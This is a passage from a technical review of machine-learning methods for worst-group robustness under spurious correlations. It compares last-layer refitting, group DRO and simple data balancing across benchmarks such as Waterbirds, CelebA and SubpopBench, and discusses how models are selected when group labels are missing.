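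The last column is harder to explain away, but it doesn't settle whether the learned features or the last layer are at fault, because neither stage has anything to rebalance when a group has no training examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues themselves found evidence that the learned features limit what refitting the last layer can achieve. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to judge objects by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 judged by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images repainted with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

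### Signs of imbalance in the features

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied how balancing only the classes affects the whole network. They trained until the loss was close to zero, without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the smaller class more often or giving it more weight in the loss improved worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain disappeared as training continued. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because the network trains on the group's few images repeatedly.

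Their remedy was to discard part of the larger class until the ratio was 2 to 1 or 3 to 1, and then sample the classes evenly from what was left. This beat the other forms of class balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, discarding images until the classes were equal worked better.

They also found a difference between groups in the features themselves. For each group g they calculated the covariance matrix of the features,

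Σ_g = (1/n_g) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄_g)(zᵢ − z̄_g)ᵀ,

where z̄_g is the group's average. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the variance of the group in the direction in which it is most spread out. Within each class, they divided the minority group's largest eigenvalue by that of the majority group. On all four datasets they tested, the ratio was at least 1 for every class, apart from one training run on CelebA. Minority images are more scattered, which presumably makes it harder to keep them all on the right side of a boundary. In most runs, the class with the largest ratio also had the largest gap in accuracy between its groups.

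This is a correlation. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the largest eigenvalue, which could account for some of the effect in a group of 56 images. LaBonte and colleagues did not test whether a group-balanced last layer would compensate for the scatter. Experiments by Izmailov and colleagues suggest it mostly would.

### Finding a good last layer without balanced data

A good last layer may exist but be hard to find from skewed data. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier on the ordinary Waterbirds training set, using features from a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. They then measured how strongly each feature responded to the bird's pixels compared with the background's. Keeping only the 100 features that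 responded most to the bird relative to the background raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. Removing background features therefore helps, but many features respond to both bird and background.

They trained a linear transformation that splits the features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. This requires group labels for the training set. A classifier on the bird part scored 78.7%, or 81.7% when they kept only that part's 20 main directions of variation. A classifier fitted to balanced images from the test set scored 82.9%, which they call an upper bound. The bound applies only to their way of fitting, without a penalty on the weights. DFR reached 88.7% in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, also with a pretrained ResNet-50 that had not trained on Waterbirds.

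More recent work keeps the backbone frozen and tries to improve the refit. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) stores the features of a small class-balanced sample of training images, 16 per class on Waterbirds, and finds the validation images with the highest loss, 64 per class. The method trains the last layer for 15 steps on the stored features, measures the new layer's loss on the hard validation images, and changes the stored features in the direction that would have reduced that loss. It repeats this many times, updating the last layer and the list of hard images as it goes. In effect, it creates training examples that target the last layer's errors. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues used an image generator to visualize edited features, waterbirds on water had turned into waterbirds on land.

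The table shows worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50. The MetaShift version tests only on cats and dogs with shelves, and the Dominoes task places a digit next to a car or truck.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| HSFM | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

Except on MetaShift, HSFM beats DFR by less than a point. Its practical advantage is using group labels only for tuning, but it still learns from the validation images. On Waterbirds, half of those images have an unusual background, and that half is likely to make up most of a list of the hardest images. The MetaShift validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so a list of up to 64 images per class includes them all, and they all show shelves, as the test images do. The method may do less well with a validation set as skewed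 as the training set.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tried HSFM on tasks with many similar classes, using a pretrained ResNet-50 that had not been trained on those tasks. On 196 kinds of car, HSFM scored 85.1%, against 84.0% for training the whole network with ERM and 32.8% for DFR. On the 200 bird species of CUB, HSFM scored 72.9%, against 75.0% for ERM and 48.3% for DFR. They acknowledge that HSFM depends on the frozen features being informative enough, and that the backbone may otherwise need further training, which would make the method slower.

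## What did the large comparisons find about which methods help?

In two large comparisons, balancing the data or refitting the last layer on balanced data did about as well as more elaborate methods. The lead over ERM varied widely with the dataset, the group labels available and how well the team had tuned ERM. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets in 2021, and Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets in 2023. Both teams ran every method themselves under common rules. Researchers who propose a training method often copy rivals' scores from earlier papers instead, which mixes differences in tuning with differences between methods.

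### Twenty methods under one set of rules

SubpopBench, the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, has six image datasets, two text datasets (MultiNLI and CivilComments) and four medical datasets. The image datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, NICO++, ImageNetBG and Living17. ImageNetBG tests a classifier on objects with swapped backgrounds, and Living17 tests it on subtypes of living things that were not in its training data.

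Nine of the 20 methods come from research on class imbalance, including ReSample, which draws the classes equally often, and CRT, which trains a network with ERM and then refits its last layer on class-balanced batches. The other 11 are ERM, mixup, IRM, six methods designed for groups (group DRO, CVaR DRO, JTT, LfF, LISA and DFR), and CORAL and MMD, which push the features of different groups towards the same distribution.

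For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on the validation set, and trained that setting again with three random seeds. At 19 runs per pair, 20 methods and 12 datasets require up to 4,560 training runs. The team did this three times, with group labels available for both training and validation, for validation only, or not at all, and trained over 10,000 models in total.

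On image data, trying 16 random combinations of settings for each method tunes ERM somewhat more thoroughly than JTT, because ERM has two settings to search, the learning rate and the batch size, while JTT has four.

### The ranking without group labels

Yang and colleagues report their main results without any group labels, which they consider the hardest but most realistic setting. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever class has the higher loss. LISA can no longer choose pairs by attribute and becomes ordinary mixup, so the two have identical scores on all 12 datasets. Weighting by group size becomes weighting by class size, which has no effect when the classes are balanced, so it scores the same as ERM on ImageNetBG and Living17.

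IRM, CORAL and MMD can't run without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over all 12 datasets, for ten of the other 17 methods.

| | What it does without group labels | Average | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Refits the last layer on class-balanced validation images | 66.2% | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| CRT | Refits the last layer on class-balanced training images | 66.1% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
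| Group DRO | Gives more weight to the class with the higher loss | 64.5% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| ReSample | Draws the classes equally often | 64.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| JTT | Repeats the images a first network got wrong | 60.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Mixup and LISA | Blend random pairs of images | 60.0% | 77.5% | 57.8% |
| ERM | Treats all images equally | 59.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| CVaR DRO | Trains on the images with the highest loss | 57.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
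| LfF | Gives more weight to images a biased network finds hard | 52.9% | 75.0% | 53.0% |

Methods that refit the last layer score highest, at 65% to 66%. Methods that balance the classes throughout training follow at about 64%, and this group includes group DRO, which can only balance classes here. JTT, CVaR DRO and LfF, which look for hard images, perform about the same as ERM or worse.

The gains were uneven across datasets. Most came from Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert and CXRMultisite. On these four, the average lead over ERM was 20 points for DFR, 16 for CRT and 14 for group DRO. On the other eight, CRT led ERM by 1.3 points on average, while group DRO and DFR were slightly behind it. CheXpert alone, where group DRO scored 74.7% and ERM 41.7%, accounts for 60% of group DRO's average lead across all twelve datasets.

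The order of the top methods also depends on whether Waterbirds is included. Much of DFR's Waterbirds score comes from the validation images, whose backgrounds are already balanced. Without Waterbirds, CRT would average 65.1% and DFR 64.2%.

### Which shifts the methods help with

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but hardly at all with attribute imbalance. Most of their datasets mix several types of shift, so the table shows worst-group accuracy on the four for which they list only one of these three types.

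| | Type of shift | ERM | Group DRO | CRT | DFR | Best of the 17 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 64.1% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

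The attribute imbalance results fit their conclusion, since even the best method, chosen in hindsight, gained less than half a point. The class imbalance results also fit, as group DRO and CRT gained about three points.

The evidence for gains under spurious correlation is weaker. On MetaShift, whose classes are nearly equal in size, group DRO and CRT gained one point and DFR lost 0.7 points. The large gains under spurious correlation came from Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite, where one class makes up between 77% and about 98% of the training data. Without group labels, these methods can correct the class proportions but have no direct way to find the shortcut. Much of the apparent progress on spurious correlations without group labels may therefore be progress on class imbalance.

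### The ranking with group labels

The results change when methods can use group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy when Yang and colleagues provided these labels for training and validation. "Group reweighting" weights each example by the inverse of its group's size.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 82.6% | 69.0% |
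| IRM | 74.5% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 83.0% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| Group reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 85.6% | 80.7% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 84.1% | 81.3% |

Yang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters in this pass by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best each method could do. The scores therefore overestimate how well the methods would do on a new dataset, but they do so for every method.

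Group DRO, group reweighting, DFR and LISA work in different ways, but their averages are within 1.3 points of one another and 11 to 12 points above ERM. Their ranking changes from one dataset to the next. IRM, which needs environments where the shortcut varies in strength, was only half a point better than ERM.

On MultiNLI, no method gained more than 0.4 points without group labels, but group DRO gained 9.2 points with them. At least on this dataset, the failure under attribute imbalance seems to come from the missing labels rather than the type of shift. But Yang and colleagues describe the overall gains under attribute imbalance as small in every setting, so MultiNLI may not be typical.

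### Simple balancing against group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues had already asked whether the specialized methods were worth using. They compared ERM, JTT and group DRO with simple methods that balance classes or groups, either by discarding examples (SUBY and SUBG) or by drawing the rarer ones more often (RWY and RWG). They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset and ran each setting five times, for a total of 7,000 runs. They tuned all seven methods on a validation set with group labels.

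The table shows worst-group accuracy, along with the median time per epoch.

| | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74 |
| SUBY | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 19 |
| RWY | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
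| RWG | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 33 |
| SUBG | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO is 1.7 points ahead of SUBG on average, but only because it leads by about nine points on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2%, while group DRO and RWG both average 81.3%. In statistical tests, the only significant difference among methods that train with group labels was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Among methods that train without them, the only significant difference was SUBY's poor result on CivilComments.

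JTT does little better than ERM in either comparison. Its average lead was 0.2 points in SubpopBench and 0.6 points in the other comparison, and it needs two extra settings and about twice the time per epoch. Simply sampling each class equally often did better than JTT in both.

SUBG's five minutes per epoch overstates its speed, because each epoch contains far fewer images. The saving depends on how much data SUBG discards and how long the best model trains. On CelebA, the best SUBG model trained for about 8 epochs on 5,548 images and the best group DRO model for about 15 epochs on all 162,770, so group DRO processed 55 times as many images, counting repeats. On Waterbirds, the best SUBG model trained for 175 epochs on 224 images and the best group DRO model for only 6 epochs on 4,795, so group DRO processed fewer images.

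Group labels in training also made results less sensitive to hyperparameter choices. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy for the five best settings ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% with RWY and from 71.4% to 72.0% with RWG. Someone who runs fewer than 50 trials could therefore end up far below RWY's published score. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying SUBG first because it trains quickly and depends little on regularization.

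### How strong is the baseline?

Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% on CelebA with ERM, while Yang and colleagues got 57.6% in SubpopBench. Tuning with group labels explains only a small part of the gap, because ERM reached just 62.6% even when Yang and colleagues tuned it on the test set.

A wider hyperparameter search probably explains more. Idrissi and colleagues varied weight decay from 0.0001 to 1 and batch size from 2 to 128, and their best ERM model on CelebA used a weight decay of 0.1. The search space Yang and colleagues list for image networks omits weight decay and includes only batch sizes from 64 to 128. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model used batches of 4 images and trained for 257 epochs, while the 5,000 steps in SubpopBench amount to 67 to 133 epochs.

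How good a specialized method looks depends largely on the strength of this baseline. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM and group DRO in three studies that provided group labels to group DRO. The 2019 figures are the best from the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | Lead | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
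| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 | 47.8% | 88.9% | 41.1 |
| Idrissi and colleagues (2021) | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 | 79.7% | 86.9% | 7.2 |
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 | 62.6% | 89.0% | 26.4 |

On CelebA, group DRO's score hardly changes between studies, so nearly all the variation in its lead over ERM comes from changes in ERM's score. On Waterbirds, both methods' scores vary between studies.

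Researchers had met the same problem in the neighbouring field of domain generalization, where the test data come from sources absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for that setting in DomainBed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, count DomainBed among several standardized comparisons with mixed results, some of which found that ERM could match or beat the newest methods. Lopez-Paz also worked on the balancing study, and SubpopBench took its tuning procedure from DomainBed.

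### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons found that simple balancing works well, but they did not find a fixed ranking of methods. In Mussard and colleagues' 2025 experiments, SUBG still performed about as well as group DRO, although the ranking of the methods changed with the number and size of the groups.

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested a harder case, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. The validation set had the same correlation, so the rare groups were almost absent there too. They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes an image just enough to flip the network's answer, which can reveal the feature the network relies on, and adds such altered images to the training data. The other two methods find the direction in the network's features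 that represents the shortcut, then either remove it or penalize the network for responding to it.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. New images plausibly help when a group has only a handful of examples, since reweighting can only repeat them. But Bender also led the team that proposed CFKD, and the study applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut rather than from the start of training, which may have hurt group DRO's results. The study also left out SUBG, RWG and RWY, so it doesn't show whether CFKD would beat them under the same conditions.

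Delzer and Bender also found that tuning became unreliable with so few minority examples in the validation set. This is a reason to be cautious about the older rankings, because Idrissi and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, tuned on the Waterbirds validation set, which has unusually many minority examples.

### What new methods still claim

Researchers keep publishing higher scores on the same datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) claims the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, among other datasets. Its baselines use hyperparameter configurations from Yang and colleagues, so if ERM would do better with other settings, the new method's reported lead over ERM is too large.

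Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, make a claim that is easier to examine because their tables separate methods by the labels they need. SAGE uses no group labels, and it works in four steps:

1. Cluster the training images of each class by their features in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The hope is that images with the same shortcut end up in the same clusters.
2. Fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce images of a given class and cluster.
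3. Generate as many new images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters, and train a ResNet-50 with ERM on the old and new images together.
4. Generate a second set, balanced across clusters, and refit the last layer on it, as in DFR.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. DISC is the method from *Discover and Cure*. MaskTune hides the image regions a network relied on most and then trains the network further, and DaC recombines parts of images. The MetaShift scores are for the version with shelves, not the one in SubpopBench.

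| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DaC | Validation | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |

SAGE scores 0.8 points higher on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift than the best older method that uses no group labels. The Waterbirds gain is about five test images if the worst group is waterbirds on land, so it is too small to mean much. DFR, a 2022 method that uses validation labels, still beats SAGE on Waterbirds and CelebA.

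Luo and colleagues took most of the older scores from earlier papers, which may not all have used the same data. MaskTune was tested on the corrected copy of Waterbirds, while SAGE's group sizes match those of the original.

The comparison also leaves out simple balancing, as does the one planned in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), whose eight baselines include group DRO, JTT and DFR but neither SUBG nor RWY. On CelebA, ReSample reached 74.1% in SubpopBench without any group labels, and RWY reached 82.9% when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it with validation labels. SAGE leads these scores by 11.6 and 2.8 points, compared with 41.1 over the ERM baseline in its own table. The two smaller leads are rough because the scores come from different experiments, but they give a better idea of what SAGE adds than its lead over ERM does.

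Most of SAGE's improvement comes from the refit. The generated training images alone raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.6% to 49.8%, while refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM network on the generated balanced set raised it to 82.6%. On Waterbirds, the extra training images gave 77.5% and the refit gave 88.6%. This is consistent with SubpopBench, where DFR and CRT did well.

Luo and colleagues also report that their generated set beat a real, group-balanced validation set on CelebA, 82.6% to 62.8%. The real set scored low because they refitted only once and without the penalty on large weights. DFR's published score, with repeated refits and the penalty, is 88.3%.

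The number of generated images matters too. Across the three sizes tested for the balanced Waterbirds set, worst-group accuracy after the refit ranged from 84.1% to 88.6%, a much wider spread than SAGE's 0.8-point lead. Choosing the size by worst-group accuracy would mean using group labels after all.

SAGE needs no group labels, but it takes a lot of computation. For CelebA, it fine-tunes a generator on two high-end graphics cards, produces 162,770 images and trains on twice the original data, and it scores 85.7%. SUBG scored 85.6% in 2021 by training on 5,548 photographs selected using group labels.

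## How necessary are group labels?

Researchers use group labels for three separate purposes, and few methods avoid them for all three, even though the nearly equal scores of SAGE and SUBG on CelebA make the labels look dispensable.

Group labels are used for training, model selection and scoring. Training requires the most labelling, since group DRO, SUBG and LISA need the group of every training image, and DFR needs the groups of the validation images it fits its last layer to. Model selection means choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training, and JTT and LfF normally rely on group labels for it. Scoring needs them because worst-group accuracy on a test set can't be calculated without knowing its groups.

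### Choosing a model without group labels

In the CelebA validation set, 182 of the 19,867 people are blond men. If a change of settings raised a network's accuracy on them from 40% to 90%, it would classify 91 more images correctly, but 91 new errors among the 16,811 people without blond hair, or 0.5% of them, would cancel the gain in average accuracy. Training that makes a network more likely to predict "blond" can easily cause more errors than that, so selecting the network with the highest average accuracy tends to eliminate those that do best on blond men.

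Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which selecting models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by over 20 points. They credit the finding to Idrissi and colleagues in one place and to Izmailov and colleagues in another.

"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" (2023) tested which selection rule works best when the validation set has no group labels. Each rule tracked a different validation measure during training and picked the checkpoint where that measure was best. The paper then compared that checkpoint's worst-group test accuracy with that of an oracle, which picks the checkpoint using the test groups themselves.

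The best selection rule was to maximize worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class. In the main comparison of six datasets, this rule fell 1.8 points short of the oracle on average, compared with 15.0 points for choosing by overall accuracy. An appendix covers all 12 datasets, and the table lists them by class imbalance, the largest class's share of the training data minus the smallest's.

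| | Class imbalance (points) | Shortfall, worst-class accuracy | Shortfall, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert | 80 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 70 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| NICO++ | 3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MultiNLI | 0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
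| ImageNetBG | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Living17 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The main comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage because its six datasets (CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments, MIMIC-CXR, MIMICNotes and MetaShift) include the four where the rule helps most. On the other six datasets, worst-class accuracy fell 2.9 points short and overall accuracy 5.3, so the advantage was about 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the main comparison.

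Most of the advantage seems to come from class imbalance. In five of the six datasets with an imbalance above 50 points, worst-class accuracy beat overall accuracy by 6 to 31 points. In the six more balanced datasets, the gain was at most 4 points. This makes sense because overall accuracy rewards a network for favouring the larger class, while worst-class accuracy penalizes it.

These shortfalls probably overstate the loss from missing labels. The oracle uses the test set, so even selection on a validation set with perfect group labels would fall a little short of it. When Yang and colleagues selected whole models with and without validation labels, selecting without them lost less than two points on average. Individual networks can lose much more, though. On CelebA, the 5.0-point shortfall has a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

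### When worst-class accuracy can stand in

A class's accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the class. Suppose the class has accuracy A and one of its groups makes up a share s of it. The group does worst when all the class's errors fall inside it, so

group accuracy ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / s.

In the Waterbirds validation set, half of all waterbirds are on land, so a network that gets 95% of waterbirds right must get at least 90% of those on land right. In the CelebA validation set, only 6% of blond people are men, so 95% accuracy on the blond class guarantees only 16% on blond men. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, the guarantee would fall to almost nothing. The small loss on Waterbirds is therefore due in large part to its balanced validation set.

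When the minority group is a small share of its class, the rule can pick the wrong network. Suppose one network is right on 95% of blond women and 45% of blond men, and another on 91% and 80%. Their accuracies on the blond class are 92.0% and 90.3%. If that is the worst class for both, the rule picks the first network, whose worst-group accuracy is 35 points lower.

Worst-class accuracy can still work when the worst group is a small share of its class, if that group does badly mainly because the class is rare. Making a network more likely to predict "blond" raises accuracy for both blond women and blond men, so the class and group scores rise together. This is probably why the rule recovers most of the lost accuracy on CelebA but not all of it.

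Selecting models by worst-class accuracy should fail when the classes are equally common and the validation set contains the same strong shortcut as the training set. If 98% of each class follows the shortcut, a classifier that uses only the shortcut has 98% worst-class accuracy and zero worst-group accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on groups that cut across classes, such as the five world regions in FMoW.

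### Inferring the groups

When the training data has no group labels, a method can look for signs that an image contradicts the shortcut, such as errors, losses or clusters of features. ExMap clusters heat maps of the image regions behind each decision. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and, according to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, looks for images that the network trained on the other half confidently misclassifies. Neither network can have memorized the images it is tested on, whereas JTT's first network is tested on its own training images and can memorize them.

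Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use margins instead of outright errors. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network briefly with ordinary training.
2. Average the features of each class's training images to get a prototype for the class.
3. Give each image a margin, which is its features' similarity to its own class's prototype minus their similarity to the other class's.
4. Split the training set at the median margin into two halves.
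5. Continue training with the IRM penalty and a second penalty on the difference in loss between the halves, saving copies of the network along the way.
6. Refit the last layer of each copy on the validation set, giving each group equal weight, and keep the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy there.

A waterbird on land should get a low margin because, early in training, its features resemble those of an average landbird. Steps 1 to 4 use only class labels. Step 6 uses true group labels to fit the last layer, set the strength of its regularization and choose among the copies. One of those copies was also included because it had the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set before the refit.

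Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their method, ProME, with others that have the same labels. ProME scored 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best of the other methods. They took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the 3.1-point lead may partly reflect differences in training.

Their controlled experiments suggest that inferred groups add little once true group labels are available. Before the last layer was refitted, margins taken from the network being trained gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 69.0% for margins from a separate frozen network. Refitting the last layer with true group labels removed this gap, with the two scoring 90.3% and 90.6%. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that specialized training gains little over ERM after a refit.

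The median split is also a crude grouping. Wang and colleagues report that images contradicting the shortcut make up 68% of the low-margin half and 1% of the high-margin half. Those figures can't come from the standard Waterbirds training set, where such images are 5% of the total and so could make up at most 10% of either half.

The same imbalance weakens the theoretical guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that low error on both halves carries over to the true groups, but the guarantee is reduced by how much each true group differs from its closest half. At most 56 of the roughly 2,400 images in a Waterbirds half, or 2.3%, are waterbirds on land. The mismatch is therefore at least 97.7%, so the highest worst-group accuracy the proof can guarantee is 2.3%.

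*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* builds the inferred groups into the network. Its method, neural classification trees (NCT), trains an ordinary classifier, then splits each class into an "easy" part that the classifier got right and a "hard" part that it got wrong. On Waterbirds, this turns two classes into four. The network learns to predict these new labels, and the method can split each part again the same way. At test time, the network picks one of the final parts, which gives both a class and an inferred group.

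The paper includes a formula for how well errors identify the rare groups. Let ρ be the share of training images that follow the shortcut and ε the share of images on which the first classifier departs from it. The share of errors that come from the minority groups is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. The figure falls quickly as the first classifier learns more about the birds or makes other mistakes, reaching 32% at ε = 0.10. Just under half the images on JTT's actual error list for Waterbirds came from minority groups. NCT's hard parts contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men, so the errors include most of these images.

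NCT chooses how often to split without using group labels. It sorts the validation images by the part the network assigns them to, calculates the accuracy in each part, and stops splitting when the lowest accuracy falls clearly below its earlier best. The paper reports that this "pseudo worst-group accuracy" closely follows the true worst-group accuracy on its benchmarks. However, every image in a part has the same predicted class, so accuracy within a part is a precision, which can fall as worst-group accuracy rises. The agreement may therefore not hold on other data.

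The stopping rule also sets only the depth of the tree. Researchers must still choose the learning rate, the minimum size of a part and the weight on the earlier labels, and the method avoids group labels only if they make all of these choices without group labels.

### Two validation images per rare group

Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, a rare group. In their April 2026 reproduction study, Delzer and Bender used far fewer images of rare groups. They built datasets of 800 training and 200 validation images, in which 98% of the images in one or both classes followed the shortcut. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

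They used four image sources in this way. One consisted of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. Two came from CelebA, with either hair colour or smiling as the class, and in the smiling task the shortcut was the opacity of an added watermark. The fourth consisted of tissue images from two hospitals. Each of the four sources had a symmetric version with two rare groups and an asymmetric version with one. A fifth source, images of ovarian follicles, was too small to resample and kept its natural proportions, so there were nine versions in all.

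To test the case where the groups are unknown, Delzer and Bender inferred them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy calculates how much each part of an image, or of a network's internal features, contributed to the network's decision. It then links images with similar patterns and arranges them into visible clusters. If the network relies on the watermark in one cluster and the mouth in another, a person can label the clusters accordingly.

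Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, and even drawing the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots gave them on only five of the nine versions. This worked almost perfectly on the brightness task. On the symmetric smiling task, SpRAy put 30 images in one rare group, but only 20% belonged there. It failed altogether on the hair colour task because the images often clustered by background colour instead of sex. On one of the hospital tasks, a black bar that appeared in a few images had a similar effect.

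The table averages worst-group accuracy over the five versions where SpRAy worked. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's features, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for using it.

| | True group labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8% | 48.4% |
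| CFKD, no group labels | 64.1% | 64.1% |

Inferred labels lowered scores by 2 to 11 points on average, even on the versions where the tool did best. Individual results varied widely. In the symmetric smiling task, group DRO scored 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the much poorer SpRAy labels. Worse labels are unlikely to have helped training, so the difference probably reflects luck in model selection.

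Delzer and Bender chose models by the average of the four group accuracies on the validation set. With two images in a rare group, one image changes that average by 12.5 points, so a large search will tend to favour settings that happened to get those images right. Wrong labels make the choice worse. With SpRAy labels on the symmetric smiling task, the RR-ClArC model they selected had an average group accuracy of 57.0% on the test set. The model ranked twelfth on the validation set would have come close to the 68.7% reached with true labels. Training with the flawed labels had therefore still produced a good model, but it was not selected because of errors in the validation labels.

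CFKD doesn't use group labels, but it needs a judge to decide whether each edited image still belongs to its original class. In this study, a network trained on data with equal groups stood in for a human expert as the judge, so the method had indirect access to balanced data. Delzer and Bender made four edits per image, so a set of 1,000 images would need about 4,000 judgments. Labelling the groups by hand would take 1,000, but the labeller, unlike a CFKD judge, would have to know the shortcut in advance.

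### Wrong labels and missing labels

The case for ignoring group labels is strongest when they contain errors. Suppose 5% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be labeled as on land, and about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land would be labeled correctly. About half of the images labeled "waterbird on land" would therefore show water, and about half of those labeled "landbird on water" would show land.

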